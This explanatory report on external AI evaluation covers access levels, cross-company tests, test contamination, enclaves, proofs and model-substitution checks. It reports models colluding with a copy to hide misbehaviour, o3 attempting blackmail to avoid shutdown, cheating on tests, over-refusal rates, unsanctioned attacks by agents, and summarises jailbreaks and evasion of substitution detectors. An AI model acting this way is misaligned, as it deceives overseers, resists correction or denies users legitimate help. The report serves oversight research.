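Everything METR's report lists as provided for testing the model counts as black-box access in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. The report doesn't list activations, gradients or fine-tuning, so this wasn't a test of white-box access. Activations might have helped METR recognise cheating, but someone would still have had to decide how to score it. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would probably have helped more.

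The access was more useful for judging the model's conduct. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

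## Sharing evaluation suites between companies and outsiders

METR partly relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders need access to the company's evaluation suite to check such scores. If they run their own suite on the company's servers instead, the company may see the questions.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI exercise of 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Because each company ran its own suite, the exercise showed how a company's tests work on another developer's model, but not whether another team could reproduce the company's scores.

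OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, usually with reasoning switched on, and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's results in the table come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* and from a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

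| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored 100% |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| OpenAI | Scheming, in 13 simulated settings with 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Blackmail to avoid being shut down | o3 attempted it in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
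| Anthropic | Requests for help with serious crimes | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme cases | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

The most useful finding for test design was a fault in one of OpenAI's graders. In a jailbreak test, a landlord who despised children and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting this. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test. The grader often misjudged polite redirections. It also made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's models, so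 a company that tests only its own models could easily miss a fault like this.

Each suite was also a better fit for its owner's models. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, most of Anthropic's tests used text-based scaffolds that went against OpenAI's recommended practice, and Claude models did much of the scoring. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, OpenAI left out the "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude doesn't have. o3 scored above 98% with that layer, so the published comparison didn't use the strongest configuration of OpenAI's models.

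OpenAI found that most of the weaknesses Anthropic reported matched problems it was already working on. It found the scenarios about whistleblowing and spiritual conversations more novel, since they went beyond the areas it usually prioritised. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that "no single research team" can explore every productive idea for a test.

Access between rivals is also fragile. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August over alleged breaches of its terms of service. Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

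### The outside review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Testing only the released version would not have shown what an attacker could make it do after retraining, so OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes the experiment.

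OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this work rather than repeat it, arguing that the experiments required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. The outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, and they could question the researchers for an hour.

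According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. It rejected a recommendation to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, to decide whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI thought dropping the test would leave a major gap.

METR (2025) had made 17 of the recommendations. It considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier model, had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added faulty laboratory procedures to the model's training data to make sure that a low score didn't just reflect a lack of practice.

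METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and its review didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR also asked what results would put a model in OpenAI's "High" capability category. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them, so METR could judge how OpenAI measured the danger but not how close the model had come to those thresholds. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

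Reviewing a suite and running it catch different mistakes. Reviewers can improve a weak design, as they did here, but they usually can't tell whether the company left out bad runs or made a coding error. An evaluator who reruns the suite can find that a score isn't reproducible, but any flaws in the questions will affect the new results too. Only a separately designed test is likely to reveal a danger that the suite doesn't cover.

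### Transluce's pilot at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a pilot with OpenAI in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. The pilot also includes some testing by Transluce itself.

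Transluce's staff may read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. They also get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw chains of thought. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on those models. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

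Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, and Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee.

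OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. It must also approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce accepts that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. The transcripts could still make the pilot more informative than the gpt-oss review, because they let outsiders compare the scores with what the models did.

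### How seen questions spoil a test

An outsider's evaluation suite is most valuable before the company has seen it. Anthropic compares training on test questions to letting students see an exam in advance. Its example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, which is so widely used that its questions are likely to be in models' training data.

If a model has memorised a share *s* of the questions, and would otherwise answer a share *a* correctly, its expected score is:

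score = s + (1 − s) × a

A model that could solve 40% of a test without having seen the answers would score 55% if it had memorised a quarter of them. Questions can enter the training data from public websites or from a company's records of what evaluators sent to its models. An agent with a web browser can also find a published answer during the test.

OpenAI disclosed in its gpt-oss work that it had trained a version of the model on hacking exercises, including the college-level ones in its test suite. It left that version's score on the college-level exercises out of the model card because a high score could have come from memorization.

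A company can also spoil a test without training on any of the questions, by using the scores to choose which checkpoint to release. Suppose it has ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50% on similar questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will typically score about 58% on a 100-question test by luck. If the company releases that checkpoint, the score will overstate the model's ability.

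A developer can sometimes game a test just by knowing how it is scored. Bucknall and colleagues describe a test that counts only how many true cases a classifier finds. A developer who knew this could score well by making the classifier flag nearly everything. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other signs to recognise an official emissions test, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

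### Private and held-out questions

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators use private or newly written tasks where possible. It also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. OpenAI took a similar approach for gpt-oss, having scientists write down procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to alter several steps. The resulting test has 52 procedures with three questions each, and no model reached OpenAI's expert threshold of 36.4%.

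Evaluators can also hold back part of a suite and compare a model's scores on the exposed and private questions. In the example above, the expected gap from memorised answers would be 15 percentage points. With 300 exposed questions and 50 private ones of equal difficulty, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, so a gap of that size would be fair evidence of a problem. If the model had memorised only a tenth of the answers, the expected gap would be 6 points, and an evaluator could easily miss it in a single test.

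Private questions lose some of their value each time an evaluator sends them to a company's servers. ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, has a "semi-private" set for commercial models and a fully private set that those models never receive. OpenAI offers some evaluators zero data retention, a promise not to store what they send. Bucknall and colleagues object that outsiders may have no way to verify this promise.

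The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, shows how much can depend on an undisclosed agreement. The research group Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished problems. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who had contributed problems complained that they hadn't known.

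Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the group should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a held-out set to check the results. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken this agreement. But the agreement didn't rule out using the problems to choose between checkpoints, which competitors without access to them couldn't do.

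### Suites on biological and cyber harm

Some suites are dangerous to share even with people who would never cheat. OpenAI's long-form biology questions, for example, cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. A question alone may reveal little, but a grader needs detailed criteria for a correct answer, and a full set of those criteria could help someone carry out an attack. A cyber suite can likewise contain working methods for breaking into a system.

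Bucknall and colleagues warn that if a government's evaluation suite draws on secret knowledge, a leak could harm national security. A government institute may therefore be unable to show its questions to the company whose model it wants to test.

### Mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with four sets of information. *P_M* is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R_M* is what the owner requires from the evaluator. *P_E* and *R_E* are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

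P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Suppose an evaluator needs a model without safeguards, which the company wants to guard closely. The company watches the queries to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but this exposes the evaluator's private test questions, so the two sides can conflict even when both act in good faith.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposed solutions protect only the company. In one earlier design, evaluators could run programs on a private model, but the company had to read and approve all the code first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each side needs. This would require no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

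One objection is that evaluators do better work when the company knows their methods. After a 2023 test by ARC, the organisation whose evaluation work became METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped more if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can often give the evaluator more information instead of learning the evaluator's methods, although the evaluator may spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

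Another objection is that the public can't scrutinize hidden tests. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators without publishing their questions. The ProtocolQA correction supports the objection, since outsiders knew about the test and had asked for checks on it. A mistake in a fully private suite may go unnoticed for much longer. Evaluators could reduce this risk by showing private questions to a few experts with no ties to the company.

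### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that lets a company and an evaluator use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
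2. The company and the evaluator check the attestation. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything inside its protected memory and runs the test.
4. It releases a single overall result, along with a new attestation that ties the result to digital fingerprints (hashes) of the model, questions and code.
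5. A public log stores the attestation, so others can later check which model and test produced the result.

The company can't see the questions, so it needs another way to make sure the answers won't reveal its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that both sides approve a program that can run the model but can't freely read its weights.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), which made the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202. At those speeds, writing 10 million tokens would take about two months in the enclave and 14 hours on the GPU, so the prototype was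 too slow for the large token budgets that agent tests now need.

To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers also had to store its weights at lower precision. This compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version on the GPU, which also had room for longer inputs. An audit of the compressed model could therefore underestimate the original's abilities. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

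Some of that hardware already exists. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Nvidia's version as the most mature such platform for AI, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work by Microsoft and Anthropic as a sign that companies can run language models in enclaves. Large models still pose a problem because they run on many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give an auditor enough information.

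Both parties must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Running the same audit on hardware from different makers would make the result harder to fake. But it would also put the secrets in more places, so breaking any one enclave could leak them.

Releasing only a single overall result protects the company's model and the evaluator's questions, but it makes errors hard to find. An evaluator who received only a final score from an enclave would miss cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's unless the scoring code detected it.

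### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets an evaluator confirm that a particular model produced an answer without having to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights, usually in much less time than the company took to create it. A "zero-knowledge" proof also ensures that the evaluator learns nothing else about the weights.

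Proving that a language model's calculations were done correctly is difficult because the model performs billions of them for every token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an established zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, and proposed a much faster method that reveals the calculations along a path through the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a model's work into chunks and proves only some of them. *Sable* (2026) proves the whole calculation, including how the model rounds its numbers, but doesn't yet hide the weights.

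| Method | Model | Measured time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 to check | The whole calculation |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Comparison with zkLLM | 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check | One path, with the weights along it exposed |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2 70B | 1,259 seconds to prove, 46 to check | 5 of 163 chunks |
| *Sable* | Qwen 2.5 32B | About 0.02 seconds per token to prove | The whole calculation |

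The 70-billion-weight run handled at most eight tokens of text, and running the model in the form the proof required took far longer than the proof itself. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from 163, so if a company had falsified one chunk of one answer, the random checks would have caught it only about 2% of the time. If the company falsified one chunk in each of 100 answers, an evaluator who sampled every answer this way would have about an 84% chance of catching it at least once.

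Full proofs are getting faster. *Sable* needed 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM did on a 13-billion-weight model, partly because it ran on a faster chip. At these rates, if proving time grew in proportion to the text, proving 100,000 tokens would take about 11 hours with zkLLM on that model and 25 to 40 minutes with Sable on a 32-billion-weight model. Another 2026 system, FlashProve, took a similar time per active weight while keeping the weights secret. It used a much larger "mixture of experts" model, which activates only some of its weights for each token.

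None of these proofs hides the questions from the company, which has to run the model and compute the proof itself. An evaluator with a secret suite would still need an enclave, a trusted intermediary or the company's promise not to keep the questions.

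## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

Proof that a particular model wrote an answer is of little use to customers who get a different model. Evaluators can test only what a company gives them, and the company may later train the model further, change its filters or rewrite its system prompt. A provider may also sell a cheaper version under the same name. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a sound evaluation can end up describing a system that nobody uses.

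### Changes between the test and the release

Outside evaluators often start work while the company is still changing the model. According to miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it.) The model can also change during a test. Apollo Research got one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January.

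For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave UK AISI and the US government's CAISI what it calls a "representative launch checkpoint", along with a version that refused less. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final safeguard configuration because of what OpenAI describes as a configuration issue in the version it provided.

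OpenAI also reports that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns with external testers. This is evidence that known attacks no longer worked, but it doesn't show how long a new team would need to find another. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe, though it acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be robust.

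The late changes undermined AISI's capability findings much less. AISI had measured a 90.5% success rate on its expert-level cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and a new filter doesn't remove the underlying skill. For this reason, evaluators sometimes test a different configuration on purpose, as in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), where the cyber filters were off.

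### Changes after the release

A company can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. If that account is right, testing the same weights under the old prompt a day earlier would have given an evaluator no warning.

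A few weeks before, OpenAI had updated the GPT-4o model itself. The version it released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on releases checked for such flattery. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout, so a reader of an older evaluation couldn't have told from the name that the evaluation no longer applied.

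Some changes are accidental. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that its programming tool Claude Code had got worse and blamed bugs it had since fixed, as Transformer noted.

A company's own reports can use one name for several systems. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it continually revises its models, so the scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it first published. GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with more computation in parallel. OpenAI mostly relied on GPT-5.5's safety results for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could matter. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it depends on the company's judgement about which differences matter.

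### Other models under the same name

The worst documented mismatches come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them at 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one service. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with the known response patterns of different models. Three more deviated substantially from the official model.

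Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own service, and about 37% through each of the three shadow services. Measured harmfulness fell at some endpoints and nearly doubled at others. Researchers who study safety through such a service could therefore wrongly accuse or clear the developer. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that their results don't cover the 14 services they didn't test.

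### Leaderboards and the best of many versions

Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, but the score belonged to a version that the public could not download. Meta's announcement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted, disclosed the difference by crediting the score to an "experimental chat version", but few readers would have taken that phrase as a warning. Willison also reproduced LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported that the version people could download ranked 32nd. The experimental version had tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons.

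Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. As with choosing the best of ten checkpoints, publishing only the best score flatters a company partly through luck. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* will on average beat the mean by:

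gain ≈ σ × m(N), where m(10) ≈ 1.5, m(20) ≈ 1.9 and m(50) ≈ 2.2

The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues give simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, which would require spreads of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose the spread arbitrarily and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a spread of only 5. LMArena's figure covers luck alone, whereas the simulation also includes real differences between variants. LMArena thinks that helping companies find their best model is a service.

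Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere or its research lab, also tested this in practice. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can withhold the lower score can use that noise to get a higher rank. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance alone is less likely to produce.

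LMArena's promise to keep collecting votes after a release deals with the luck in the earlier scores, since new votes don't depend on which variant did well before. They help only if they are collected on the model that customers get.

### How a statistical identity test works

Suppose an outsider suspects that a service has changed or replaced a model. Comparing single answers is useless, because a model gives different answers to the same question. The outsider has to compare two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method for doing so:

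1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 scraps of Wikipedia text, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine with the same settings.
3. Measure how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character in the same position. Do this for pairs within each set and for pairs with one answer from each.
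4. Combine these into a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy: agreement within the reference set, plus agreement within the service's set, minus twice the agreement between the sets.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference. If at most 5% of these distances are as large as the observed one, conclude that the service differs.

An example with one-word answers shows why the distance works. If the reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, two of its answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the service gives each answer half the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.50, and an answer from the reference model agrees with one from the service with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the models were identical, it would be zero apart from sampling noise, which the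 fifth step allows for.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a hidden watermark in their text. Gao and colleagues then tried it in summer 2024 on 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

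A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. The distance correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on a programming test, and a bug or an undocumented setting can get an endpoint flagged as easily as a cheaper model can.

### Newer tests and their limits

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider might avoid being caught substituting another model. Asking the model its name fails because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one. Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing between a model and a compressed copy of it. The method of Gao and colleagues also detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the substitute, or by recognising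 well-known test questions and answering those with the real model. Log-probabilities give stronger evidence, but many services don't offer them.

Honest providers also complicate the check, because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes. It also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed, between its lowest and high settings. A company that changed its default effort could therefore appear to have replaced the model.

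*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. A tester with the claimed model's weights computes how surprising each returned token is to that model, *s_t*, and compares this with the average surprise the model itself would expect at that point, *H_t*. With σ_t² for the expected variance, a whole answer gets the score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

If the provider uses a higher temperature, all the answers score higher, so the tester picks the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores of genuine answers followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would score above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

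API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of the 2024 test never detected it in the controlled short-answer comparison. API-TAIL did worst in the case most relevant to silent updates, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never raised an alarm when that substitute answered 10% of requests, and did so only 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

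All of this is much harder for closed models, since outsiders have no weights to use as a reference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator could adapt this by saving a few hundred answers from the checkpoint tested before release and later giving the public version the same prompts. But the company would have already seen those prompts, so it could cheat by recognising them and sending them to the old checkpoint. A tester with downloadable weights can avoid this problem by writing new prompts for each test.

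A test on ordinary text would also miss most changes to safeguards. The cyber filters on GPT-5.5 hardly affect a request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, so two versions with very different filters could pass as identical.

### Version names, old versions, signed records and repeat tests

Arena has turned some of these lessons into rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Companies may still test several private variants, but the score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the release.

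A leaderboard can enforce such rules because companies want to appear on it. Evaluators of safety have less leverage, and each remedy they might ask for costs the developer something:

| Remedy | What an outsider gains | What it misses | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version names | Can cite and request the exact model tested | Changes to prompts, filters and servers, unless the name covers them | A new name and a notice to customers for each change; no quiet fixes |
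| Access to old versions | Can repeat an old test or compare two versions | Which version customers get | Chips and staff to keep each version running; old flaws stay within reach |
| Signed records | Can show later what the company declared on a given date | Whether the servers ran what the company declared | Little computing, but careful tracking of every component |
| Repeat tests | Learns whether a result still holds | Changes between tests | Computing, staff time and perhaps a later release |

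Fixed names work well for weights, which rarely change, but badly for filters. A company that learns of a new jailbreak may need to update its filters within hours and shouldn't have to wait for a new version number, so a dated log of filter changes would be more practical.

Keeping old versions available to every customer is the most expensive remedy. The company could cut the cost by storing the weights and restarting an old version only when an evaluator asks. This would also keep a model with a known flaw away from the public.

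For a signed record, the company computes hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the settings, then signs a dated list of them. Changing one word of the prompt produces a completely different hash. The company can publish the hashes without publishing the prompt, and an evaluator who has seen the prompt in confidence can check that it matches. A signature makes a false declaration easier to prove later, but showing that the declared system produced the answers requires something like a secure enclave.

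Repeat tests are the only one of the four that measures behaviour again, and evaluators can run fewer of them by using a cheap identity check to decide when a full test is worthwhile. An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one chip. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a daily check would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce that to about one, if the errors are independent, but would delay the discovery of a real change. Safeguards need their own repeat tests, in which people try to break them. These tests take longer than the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5, because finding one jailbreak is quicker than gaining confidence that none remains.

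Evaluators can't repeat a test if the company stops inviting them. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

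## Leaks, theft and accidents in outside testing

AI companies often cite theft and misuse as reasons to limit what outsiders can see, but most known thefts and leaks involved ordinary customer accounts, employees or contractors. In 2026, AI agents caused more serious trouble by breaking into real organisations' computers during tests, both at outside evaluators and at OpenAI itself.

### Copying a model through its outputs

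Anyone who can query a model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copy doesn't contain the original's weights, but it can pick up much of the original's ability. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models using large numbers of automated queries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which collects past cases of each kind of leak, points out that OpenAI alleged abuse of its public interface, not a break-in. The British defence think tank RUSI published the paper with support from Google.

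Some of the extra access evaluators ask for would make copying more efficient. If a copier has only the original's text, each token shows which word the original happened to choose. If the copier also has the original's probability *p_i* for each candidate token, training can adjust the copy's own probabilities *q_i* to minimise:

loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

With log-probabilities, each output token comes with information about all the candidate tokens. Evaluators can use them instead of sampling the same answer a hundred times, and so could someone trying to copy the model. Raw chains of thought would also help a person copying the model, because they show how it reached its answers.

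The idea that an evaluator would use its access this way is conjecture. A company might also struggle to tell copying from honest testing. For example, the 54-configuration plan described earlier would send 135,000 systematic queries, which could look much like distillation to someone monitoring the traffic.

### What word probabilities revealed in 2024

Log-probabilities can also expose part of a model's structure. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied the last step of a language model's calculation, which turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

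z = W h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes all their scores from only *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The scores can therefore vary in only *d* independent ways, however many prompts someone tries, and counting those ways reveals the width.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover all of this last layer, *W*, from two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage. They found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

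This was a demonstration by researchers who reported it to the companies. It recovered only one of the model's many layers, which is not enough to run a copy. But it showed that a feature offered to ordinary customers revealed facts the companies considered secret, so the companies have some reason to be careful about offering it again. A company could give log-probabilities to a few evaluators under contract without making them available to the public.

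### Misuse of models without safeguards

Criminals would like to get hold of an evaluator's helpful-only model, or one with its filters off. In 2023, the makers of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, had to build it on GPT-J 6B, a small open model. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code software in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations, even though the product had safeguards. A leading model without safeguards would presumably be more useful to criminals.

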